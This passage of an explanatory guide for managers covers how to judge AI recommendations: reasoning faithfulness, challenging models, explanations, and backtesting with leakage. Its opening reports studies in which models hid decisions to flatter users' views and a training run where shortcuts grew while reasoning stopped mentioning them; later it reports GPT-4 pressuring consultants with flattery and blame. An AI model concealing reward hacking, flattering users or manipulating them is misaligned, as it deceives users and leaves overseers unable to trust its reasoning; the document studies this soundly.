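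For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision to match the user's leaning less often when evidence of that leaning came through the tool than when it came in a message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the leaning from raw emails than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool by at most seven points. Some answers may have matched the user's leaning by coincidence, with no decision to record. The researchers limited this by counting only scenarios in which the same model took no firm side without the evidence. The scenarios concerned politics, ethics and similar matters, not investments, but a director whose assistant can search the company's mail has the same problem, because the mail may show the director's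 enthusiasm for the premium brand.

Training can also make reasoning text less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

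In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of the shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Even at the end of the penalised run, the reasoning mentioned most of the shortcuts, but anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that it was improving. A buyer who plans to rely on a model's reasoning can reasonably ask the supplier whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote there.

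### Challenging the model in conversation

The director could instead question the recommendation in the same chat. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick in which consultants did this on a very similar task. The consultants, from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output. These consultants asked for clarification and justification, checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies and argued for alternatives.

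The model's replies escalated in three stages. At first it restated its recommendation more forcefully, with more statistics. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analysis that the users had not requested. If the consultant kept questioning the recommendation, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and appeals to partnership. One reply apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had failed to supply any financial data.

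The researchers recommend training staff to recognise these tactics, checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic answers instead of confident narratives. They also suggest that organisations use "judge agents", separate language models set up to criticise the first model's output and raise counterarguments.

These findings are better evidence of how a model can reply to a challenge than of how often its replies mislead people. A tally of persuasive tactics doesn't show how many consultants changed their minds because of them. The 72 consultants were also not a random sample of users. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study had 244 consultants, so the 72 were probably only those who challenged the model. Consultants who noticed something wrong may have been more likely to challenge the model and to keep challenging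 it.

The writer Stephen Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023. He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer, and says that as a student he might well defend his own approach against a professor's expert judgement. The designers of the case did score one answer as correct, so the model could defend a wrong one, and Walsh reports that it did. Still, Downes is right that defending an answer is not an error in itself, since a good analyst would also defend a good answer. But if a model defends right and wrong answers alike, its defence of a recommendation doesn't help the director judge whether that recommendation is right.

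Tests of later models have found the opposite failure, in which models abandon their answers when challenged. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often models switched to a challenger's answer when given a rebuttal to their own. GPT-4.1 switched in 36.2% of cases when the rebuttal came as the next message in a conversation, and in 26.5% when it compared the two answers side by side as a judge. Most of the models tested also switched more often in conversation, though the smaller GPT-4o-mini switched more often as a judge. Averaged over the models, the most effective casual objection led to a switch 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a fully argued rebuttal.

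The problem has persisted since GPT-4.1. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, reports that even leading models can give way to persistent misleading arguments from users. A director who argues with a newer model may therefore get agreement where the consultants got resistance, but that agreement is no more reassuring. If the model switches to the budget brand after two sceptical messages, it may have corrected an error or merely responded to the director's tone.

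### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) summarises an experiment, reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, that shows how a conversation with a model can affect a person's own judgement. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent price chart for the chip maker Nvidia and privately forecast the share price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

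The ChatGPT group raised its price forecasts by $5.11 on average, and the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, while discussion had made forecasts more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, and the discussion group became less likely to do so.

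The evidence for the shift towards optimism is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the type of consultation probably caused the difference between them. But all the forecasts were for Nvidia's share price, so which group was more accurate depended heavily on how that one price moved, and a sharp rise could have favoured the optimists. The ChatGPT group also had no colleagues to talk to, so some of the gap may reflect the value of colleagues rather than the effect of ChatGPT. This version of ChatGPT also had no live market data.

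Separate evidence suggests that language models tend towards this kind of optimism. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that the models' short-term forecasts project past trends too far forward, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow. ChatGPT would have done little to help an executive who had just seen Nvidia's chart climbing avoid the same mistake.

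Models can still forecast better than managers. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest over 30 live crowdfunding projects, all launched after the models' training data ended. The models compared the projects in pairs and ranked them by how much money they would raise. The top models were significantly more accurate than the 346 managers and three trained investors, the best of whom picked the winner in three comparisons out of five. The tournament scored the models' own rankings against what happened, whereas the Nvidia experiment scored people after a chat, so a model could do well in the tournament and still leave its users overconfident.

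### Checks outside the conversation

A written rationale is useful as a list of claims to check, whether or not those claims influenced the model's recommendation. In the brand case, suppose the model writes that the premium range earns twice as much profit as the budget range, and gives sales of £5 million at a 30% margin for the premium range and £12 million at 10% for the budget range. Those figures give profits of £1.5 million and £1.2 million, which would make the premium range's profit only 25% higher.

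The director then looks for the source of the 30%. The company's accounts show a premium margin of 22%, which makes the profit £1.1 million, less than the budget range earns. Perhaps the 30% came from an article about another country's supermarkets, or the model produced it without any source. If the model cites a document, the director or a colleague should open it and find the figure, because a real document can still be about a different market or year. If the director asks the model whether the figure is right, that answer will need checking too. The model's stated confidence is also weak evidence. A researcher quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* says AI "appears not to engage in introspection, at least not skillfully".

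Even correct figures may not support the recommendation. Both profits in the example come from existing sales, but the director has to decide where new money would earn more. To help with that decision, the finance department would have to estimate what each brand could sell with and without the investment. A fluent rationale can easily leave out such an estimate, and checking the stated claims one by one won't reveal the omission.

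An independent second opinion can show what the same evidence would suggest to someone starting afresh. The director gives a colleague, or a different model, the original documents and the question, but not the first answer, its reasons or any sign of which brand the director prefers. The colleague writes down a choice and the main grounds for it before seeing what the first model recommended. Opening a new chat may not be enough to make a model's opinion independent, because a model that keeps a memory of earlier conversations or can search the director's mail may still receive the preference that the director left out. The BCG researchers' judge agents may find faults in the first answer, but they have to see it to criticise it, so they don't provide an independent opinion.

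Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share a bias. If both recommend the premium brand because its sales have been rising, they may both be extending a trend too far, as Chen and colleagues found with share prices. A co-worker who knows that last year's growth came from a rival's closure could help more than consulting a third model would.

If the two opinions differ, the director should look for the fact or assumption behind the disagreement instead of asking for arguments for each side. For example, if one opinion is based on an assumed margin of 30% and the other on a 22% margin from the accounts, the finance department can settle it. If they differ on whether the goal is profit next year or market share in five years, checking can't show which is right, and the director has to decide what the company wants.

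## Whether explanations help people catch bad recommendations

An explanation can misdescribe how a model works and still be useful if it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. It does this if people who see it follow right recommendations more often, and wrong ones less often, than people who don't. Increased agreement with the tool isn't enough to show that an explanation helps, because people who simply trust the tool more will follow both kinds of recommendation more often.

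Suppose the food chain's planning tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, shop managers follow 56 of the right ones and override 10 of the wrong ones, for 66 good decisions. After head office adds explanations, they follow 72 of the right ones but override only 6 of the wrong ones. Good decisions rise to 78 even though the managers catch fewer errors, and they would have made 80 by following every recommendation unread. If only 40 of the 100 recommendations had been right, the same change in the managers' habits would have cut good decisions from 58 to 54.

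### Readable models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gave an early warning that showing people how a model works might not help them catch its bad recommendations. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same prediction, but only some participants also saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of two or eight inputs such as floor area and number of bathrooms.

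People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model's predictions noticeably more closely than people who couldn't see the formula, although the model was more accurate than they were. The first experiment ended with two unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected these prices less than those who could not.

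The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd apartments. Two later experiments support this. When participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen flagged an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

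The participants were members of the public, so an experienced shop manager might still be able to spot a bad line in a readable model. But the result suggests that a short note such as "this shop has never run this promotion before" may help people catch an error more than seeing the full formula would.

### Explanations of used-car advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written in prose. The 240 participants, from Germany and Austria, had experience buying or assessing used cars but did not do so professionally. Each looked at 16 listings from a German website, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 advised them on every car. Three automotive experts had independently established the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings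 so that the advice was right three quarters of the time.

Half of the participants saw a short explanation with the advice. They followed right advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% for the other half, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases, compared with 40.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations therefore raised the share of correct decisions from about 62% to about 65%, but there was no sign that they helped people notice bad advice. A participant who followed all the advice would have been right 75% of the time.

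Each person saw only about four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, whether helpful or harmful, on how often people caught errors.

The researchers also showed half of the participants two extra verdicts alongside the overall one, one that the model had reached from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone. These participants followed more of the right advice (74.7%, against 69.8% for the others) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.8%, against 41.9%), and this time both differences were significant. If the advice had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, the extra verdicts would have made their decisions slightly worse.

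The harm occurred when the two verdicts agreed. Participants who could see the agreement overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for those who could not. Those who saw it seem to have taken it as confirmation, although the researchers had made the advice equally reliable whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share its errors. Seeing disagreement changed almost nothing. In a real tool, disagreement might be a useful warning, but these participants could not learn that because nobody told them how their decisions turned out.

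### Showing the evidence instead

A tool can also show the material behind its answer and leave the reader to judge. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared showing this material with giving explanations at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

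One group judged answers using the full article, another using the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last using a language model's explanation. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, while those with explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors.

The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. The result is therefore evidence against explanations that defend an answer, which are common, but weaker evidence about a model that a company has asked to look for faults. Extracts can leave out the sentence that matters. The researchers suggest that the full document may be safer for complicated questions.

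*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research, and all of them could open two documents the system had drawn on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither.

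People who saw an explanation of the verdict used 76.1% of right verdicts and 39.5% of wrong ones. Those who saw no explanation used 72.8% and 35.5%, and those who saw an explanation of uncertainty used 71.4% and 32.1%. The differences between groups were not significant. Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and the system's explanation in 51.8%.

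Explanations also seem to have led people to read fewer of the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them, but Irons and colleagues' results suggest that people would have missed more errors.

Where the evidence appears on the screen probably affects whether people open it. Warren and colleagues put the documents next to the verdict, and almost everyone opened at least some of them. In an earlier study they cite, which linked to outside pages, participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. People who open the evidence may still judge it poorly. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

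### The allocators at Tapestry

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, the New York fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its subjects were the company's allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each store. They were doing their normal jobs, unlike online volunteers, who have little at stake and no long experience of the task.

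For half of the decisions, the recommendation came from a rule that allocators could understand, a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. In an invented example, a store sold 12 handbags last week, eight the week before and 10 the week before that. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average is 6 + 2.4 + 2 = 10.4. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that both tools gave recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

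The allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than the readable rule's, and got better results with it. The researchers say the two tools performed similarly, so the difference came largely from how the allocators used the recommendations. When they overruled the readable rule, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue.

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten allocators, two managers and two of the developers. Allocators who disliked a recommendation from the simple rule looked at the sales figures behind it and invented an explanation for what had gone wrong. An allocator might decide that last week's sales of 12 handbags included a purchase by a tour group, and cut the order to seven. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, which means rejecting a recommendation because of a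 mistaken belief that one understands a complex process. With the opaque model, allocators had nothing on which to base such an explanation.

Such a story can also be correct, as it probably was for the supermarket managers who moved orders to quiet days. An allocator who overrules a readable rule may know something the rule leaves out or may wrongly think they do, and the two feel much the same at the time.

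The allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. When they were unsure what demand would be, they took their colleagues' involvement as a reason to accept its recommendations, which the researchers call "social proofing the algorithm". The two tools differed in how easy they were to read, what data they used and who had worked on them, so the experiment can't show how much of the higher acceptance came from opacity alone.

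When people accept a tool because their colleagues were involved with it, their acceptance is no evidence that the tool is accurate. The allocators would have had the same reason to trust the opaque model if it had been poor, and the company would have lost sales as a result. Colleagues who test a tool may well produce evidence, such as a record of its recommendations and what the stores then sold. That record is worth asking for, and it is just as useful to a manager who has never met the testers.

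An explanation can mislead readers when it matches what they already believe. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) covers a field experiment at a European public employment agency, where counsellors saw a program's assessment of each jobseeker's risk. Some also saw a SHAP chart of the six inputs that contributed most to it. The paper warns that counsellors become more confident when such a chart confirms their own view of a case, although the match does not justify the extra confidence.

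Seeing a model's results appears to be a better basis for trust than being able to interpret the model. In the interactive prediction task in *Will We Trust What We Don’t Understand?*, making a model interpretable did not robustly increase people's trust, while telling them how the predictions had turned out had a larger and more reliable effect.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations failed to expose errors because they described how the system reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. They cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue that an explanation is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject the answer. For a busy manager, that check also has to take less effort than working out the answer from scratch.

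Suppose the planning tool recommends ordering no yoghurt and gives as its reason that the shop has 40 pots in stock. The manager can look in the fridge, and if it is empty, the recommendation is wrong. Looking takes perhaps 15 seconds, so he could check 200 products in 50 minutes. Making his own forecasts, at three minutes each, would take ten hours. A reason such as "Promotion +30" is much less useful. He can quickly confirm there is a promotion, but he would have to do the forecasting himself to find out whether it will sell 30 extra pots.

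Readers can check an argument about a logic question because the question contains everything they need. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model alone got 60% of the questions right. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and people who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right.

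Participants with these explanations also recovered from more of the model's errors than any other group, but still from fewer than half, compared with 27.5% for participants who saw only the answers. These figures imply that they accepted more than 87% of the right answers, up from 62.5% with answers alone, so most of the gain in accuracy came from agreeing with the model when it was right. Being easy to check can't be the whole reason for the gain, since explanations written by experts for the same task raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

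Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose a task where readers could not check the answer. They gave high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with four right and four wrong answers from a language model. Each participant earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The results imply these approximate rates:

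| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

People shown only an argument for the answer accepted more right answers but rejected fewer wrong ones. People shown arguments for and against did better on both. But the rise in the share of wrong answers rejected, from 47% to 53%, could easily be chance, because each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them. The full reasoning text led to just as many correct judgements overall (60.4%) as arguments on both sides. Arguments on both sides look preferable mainly where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

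A commercial director choosing between two brands can't check a model's recommendation directly. Asking the model for the best case against its recommendation takes a minute and may help, but checking its figures against the company's accounts will usually be more informative.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle wrong answers from AI systems. They concluded that cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete.

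Inconsistencies are easy to check for because the reader needs only the text. If a tool recommends doubling an order because sales have halved, the manager has good reason to stop. One participant in a study by Warren and colleagues wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three different kinds of task, and worked better than general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed an experiment in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. A supplier could therefore help shop managers more by telling them that the forecasts are poor in the first fortnight after a product launch than by adding a general disclaimer to every screen.

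The food chain could run a small experiment before paying for an explanation feature. Head office picks 20 past recommendations, ten sound and ten that a careful manager could have recognised as wrong at the time, perhaps because of a false stock record. Half of the 40 shop managers see them with explanations and half without, and everyone marks which ones they would follow. Each group makes 200 judgements on the sound recommendations and 200 on the wrong ones, so a difference between the groups of less than about ten percentage points on either set could well be chance. The managers will be more alert than on an ordinary morning, when most recommendations are sound. If explanations don't help them catch errors even in the experiment, the chain has little reason to expect them to help in daily use.

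## Backtesting against known outcomes

A backtest compares what a tool would have recommended on past dates with what then happened. The food chain already has much of the evidence it needs to test its planning tool this way, because its records include what each shop ordered, sold and threw away on every day of the past few years. Nobody has to understand the model to run a backtest, but a small mistake in the set-up can make a poor tool look excellent.

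### Running the test

The chain's analyst and the supplier can run the test in six steps:

1. Freeze the tool. The supplier fixes one version and its settings, and changes neither until the test is over.
2. Choose the dates before anyone has seen a result. For next-day orders, these could be all of last year's trading days outside the Christmas weeks.
3. Take the first date and give the tool only what the chain knew that night.
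4. Save the recommended order before anyone looks up the sales.
5. Compare the order with what happened, and do the same for the baseline, such as the order that the shop manager placed at the time.
6. Move forward to the next date, add the records that had arrived by then, and repeat.

Forecasters call this rolling-origin evaluation. The origin is the date from which the tool forecasts, and it moves forward through the records. A test from a single date could cover an easy week, while a year of dates includes promotions, heatwaves and bank holidays. Some analysts instead set aside a random fifth of the days for testing and fit the model to the rest. The model can then use data from both Tuesday and Thursday to forecast Wednesday, although in real use Thursday's data would not exist yet.

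If the supplier fitted a learned model to the whole year's sales in December, the model has already learned from the March sales it has to forecast in the backtest. The supplier therefore has to refit the model for each date in March, using only earlier records. The fitting method stays frozen, but the fitted numbers change as they would in normal use.

The test should also follow the real ordering timetable. If shops have to order chilled food two days ahead, a backtest of one-day forecasts makes the tool look more accurate than it would be in use. Even a careful test can't fully check forecasts for times when a shelf ran empty, because nobody recorded how much more customers would have bought.

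### When the supplier won't share the model

Managers can backtest a tool without seeing its code, because they only need its recommendations. The chain can send the tool's supplier its records up to a Sunday night in March, receive its recommended orders for Monday, and only then send Monday's sales. This way, the supplier can't adjust the orders to results it hasn't seen. The model may still have been trained on another customer's data from that March, so the chain should ask for the date of the model's latest training data.

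If the supplier insists on running the backtest itself, the chain should ask for the full list of recommendations so its own analyst can redo the scoring. It should also ask how a simple baseline did on the same dates, how many versions of the tool the supplier tried, and which products, shops and dates the test left out. A test that covers only products still on sale leaves out the ones that failed, and those are probably the ones shops over-ordered.

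Published research often omits this information too. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies of AI systems that trade on financial markets. Only 50 reported splitting their data in time order, 48 reported a control for companies that had dropped out of the market, and 47 reported trading costs. Some of the others may have taken these precautions without reporting them, but a buyer couldn't tell.

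### Scoring mistakes by what they cost

The table covers four weeks of demand for one yoghurt in one shop. It compares the tool's orders with a standing order of 120 pots and with a simple rule that orders whatever customers wanted the week before. Customers wanted 95 pots in the week before the test, so the rule's first order is 95.

| | Demand | Tool | Last week's demand | Standing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
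| Week 1 | 100 | 105 | 95 | 120 |
| Week 2 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 120 |
| Week 3 | 90 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Week 4 | 110 | 105 | 90 | 120 |
| Mean absolute error | | 7.5 | 18.75 | 15 |
| Cost | | £150 | £420 | £120 |

The mean absolute error is how far the orders missed on average, whether they were too high or too low. The tool's error is (5 + 10 + 10 + 5) / 4 = 7.5 pots, which is half that of the standing order and well below that of the simple rule.

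The ranking changes when errors are weighted by cost. Suppose a missing pot costs the shop £8, in lost profit and annoyed customers, and a wasted pot costs £2. Over the four weeks, the tool ordered 15 pots too many in total and 15 too few, which cost 15 × £2 + 15 × £8 = £150. The standing order wasted 60 pots but never ran short, so it cost £120.

The error counts ten pots too many and ten too few equally, but being short costs the shop four times as much. Ordering one more pot loses £2 if it doesn't sell and saves £8 if it does. At a 20% chance of selling, the expected saving (0.2 × £8) equals the expected loss (0.8 × £2), so the extra pot is worth ordering whenever the chance is higher. The shop should therefore order enough to meet demand in about 80% of weeks, which is usually more than the best guess. The tool ordered close to its best guess, the same fault Bertsimas and Kallus found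 in their simulated warehouses.

If the two costs were swapped, the tool's orders would still cost £150, but the standing order would cost £480. A manager therefore has to estimate the two costs, at least roughly, before looking at the results.

The standing order of 120, however, is the cheapest fixed order for these four weeks, which nobody could have known in advance. A fair test would use a standing order based on earlier weeks. If demand in the previous four weeks was 90, 105, 100 and 95, the cheapest fixed order for those weeks was 105. That order would have cost £200 in the test weeks, £50 more than the tool.

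The same rule applies to improvements. Adding ten pots to each of the tool's orders would have cut its cost to £80, so the forecasts are probably worth keeping. But the figure of ten is based on the tool's worst shortfall. The supplier should use earlier weeks to set the margin and later ones to test it.

### How much a few cases can prove

Four weeks are too few to prove anything, and 50 cases prove less than many people expect. Suppose the chain counts an order as right if it falls within an agreed distance of demand, and the tool gets 45 of 50 right. The observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The range comes from a standard formula, the 95% Wilson interval:

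(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.9), n is the number of cases (50) and z is 1.96. With 450 right out of 500, the range narrows to about 87% to 92%.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a tool fails seriously in 5% of cases, the chance of seeing no serious failures in 60 cases is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. So a tool with no serious failures in 60 cases could still have a failure rate of about 5%. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives roughly the highest plausible failure rate. To bring that rate down to 1%, the chain would need about 300 clean cases.

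These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Orders from 40 shops on one hot Saturday are closer to one case than to 40, because the same weather affected demand at all of them. Many days across different seasons provide better evidence than many shops on a few days.

The comparison with the baseline needs the same caution. If the tool got 45 of 50 orders right and the managers got 42, only the orders where one was right and the other wrong help to compare them. Suppose the tool was right on six of these and the managers on three. A fair coin gives six or more heads in nine tosses about a quarter of the time, so luck could easily explain the tool's lead.

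Luck becomes a bigger problem when a supplier tries many versions and presents the best. Say that a worthless version has a 5% chance of passing the chain's test. If the supplier tries 20 worthless versions, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%, so at least one passes with probability 64%. (Versions that share most of their code tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the figure somewhat.)

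The chain can protect itself by holding back the most recent three months of records. The supplier picks its best version using the older data, and the chain tests only that version on the held-back months. A worthless version that got through by luck has only a 5% chance of passing again. The held-back months can serve as this check only once, because if the version fails and the supplier adjusts it and retests it on the same months, those months are now being used to choose the version.

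### Leakage in ordinary records

Leakage is information in a test that would not have been available when the decision was made. It can get in even if every record carries the right date, because organisations correct their records afterwards.

In 2026, Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ERA, a Google AI system that writes forecasting software, had predicted American COVID-19 hospital admissions with 11% less error than a leading forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combines from the work of many teams. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, attributed nearly all of this improvement to leakage. Hospital figures often change for weeks as late reports arrive. The CDC's forecast had used the figures available at the time, while ERA's backtest used the corrected ones.

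The two forecasts were equally accurate when the latest figure later changed by 1% or less, but ERA's error was 31% lower when the figure changed by more than 25%. The nine cases with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of ERA's total advantage.

ERA may still have been a good system. Bracher and Funk note that a substantially revised version competed in real time the following season and topped the leaderboards for all three diseases it covered. That result supports the revised version, but it doesn't make the 11% good evidence for the original.

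The food chain's records have similar problems. Staff correct the stock records after a count, and the promotions calendar may list only the promotions that went ahead. The weather file holds actual temperatures, but the tool would have had only a forecast on the night of the order. The chain can start saving a copy of all these records every night. For past dates without a copy, its analyst can check whether the tool's advantage comes mainly from the days with the largest corrections.

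### Language models that remember the outcome

Language models add a form of leakage that careful record-keeping can't prevent, because a model's training text may describe the outcome. A backtest on events before the training cutoff, the date at which that text ends, may therefore measure recall instead of the ability to predict.

In July 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock-market code and the date, and asked it to answer whether the shares had gone "up", "down" or "unknown". The model put a probability of about 99.99% on "up". If a backtest gave the model the headline about the loan, a correct forecast would therefore be very weak evidence that it can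 predict share prices from news.

Gao and colleagues tested this by adding the model's probabilities for "up" and "down" for each company and date. The total is near one when the model treats the outcome as known and near zero when it doesn't. The average total was well above zero for years before the December 2023 cutoff and fell almost to zero immediately afterwards.

The model's forecasts from news headlines worked better where this total was high. A typical increase in the total (one standard deviation) strengthened the link between forecast and share price by about 32%. The effect disappeared for 2024, after the cutoff. The test takes few resources, but it needs the probabilities behind the model's answer, which many chat products don't display.

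Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 477 yes-or-no questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The researchers scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores between questions whose outcomes the models could remember and questions whose outcomes they could not.

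An analyst who checked the models' written reasoning for the leak would have found almost no sign of it. When asked for their reasoning, the models trained to reason made no reference to later events in 98.8% of what they wrote, yet their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models (0.097, against 0.067).

Questions from different periods could also differ in difficulty, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training text stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have remembered, so memory probably explains much of the difference. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also had more recent background knowledge, which is a legitimate advantage in forecasting.

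A model that can search the web may also find the answer there. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's date filter to search for pages published before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, a page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some sites had updated old pages without changing the date, and others had put links to new stories beside old articles. On 93 questions with a revealing page, a model scored 0.242 (lower is better) when given clean pages, barely better than always answering 50%, and 0.108 when given strongly leaking ones.

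Even the choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test in 2025 that includes an old question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. A model could work this out without knowing anything about her health.

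### Measuring and correcting for memory

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can raise false alarms about memorisation, because scores can fall over time even when the model has memorised no answers. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the earlier of these questions, as their background knowledge became more out of date for the later ones.

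A little memory can distort a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie describe a forecast that memory has pulled a fraction w of the way from the honest figure towards the truth. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the squared error falls by the proportion

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose a model with no memory of an event's outcome gives the event a 40% chance, and it happens. The error is 0.6 and the squared error is 0.36. If memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09. This partial memory gives 75% of the improvement that full memory would. The distortion is largest where the forecast without memory would have been worst, so a backtest hides the failures a manager most needs to see.

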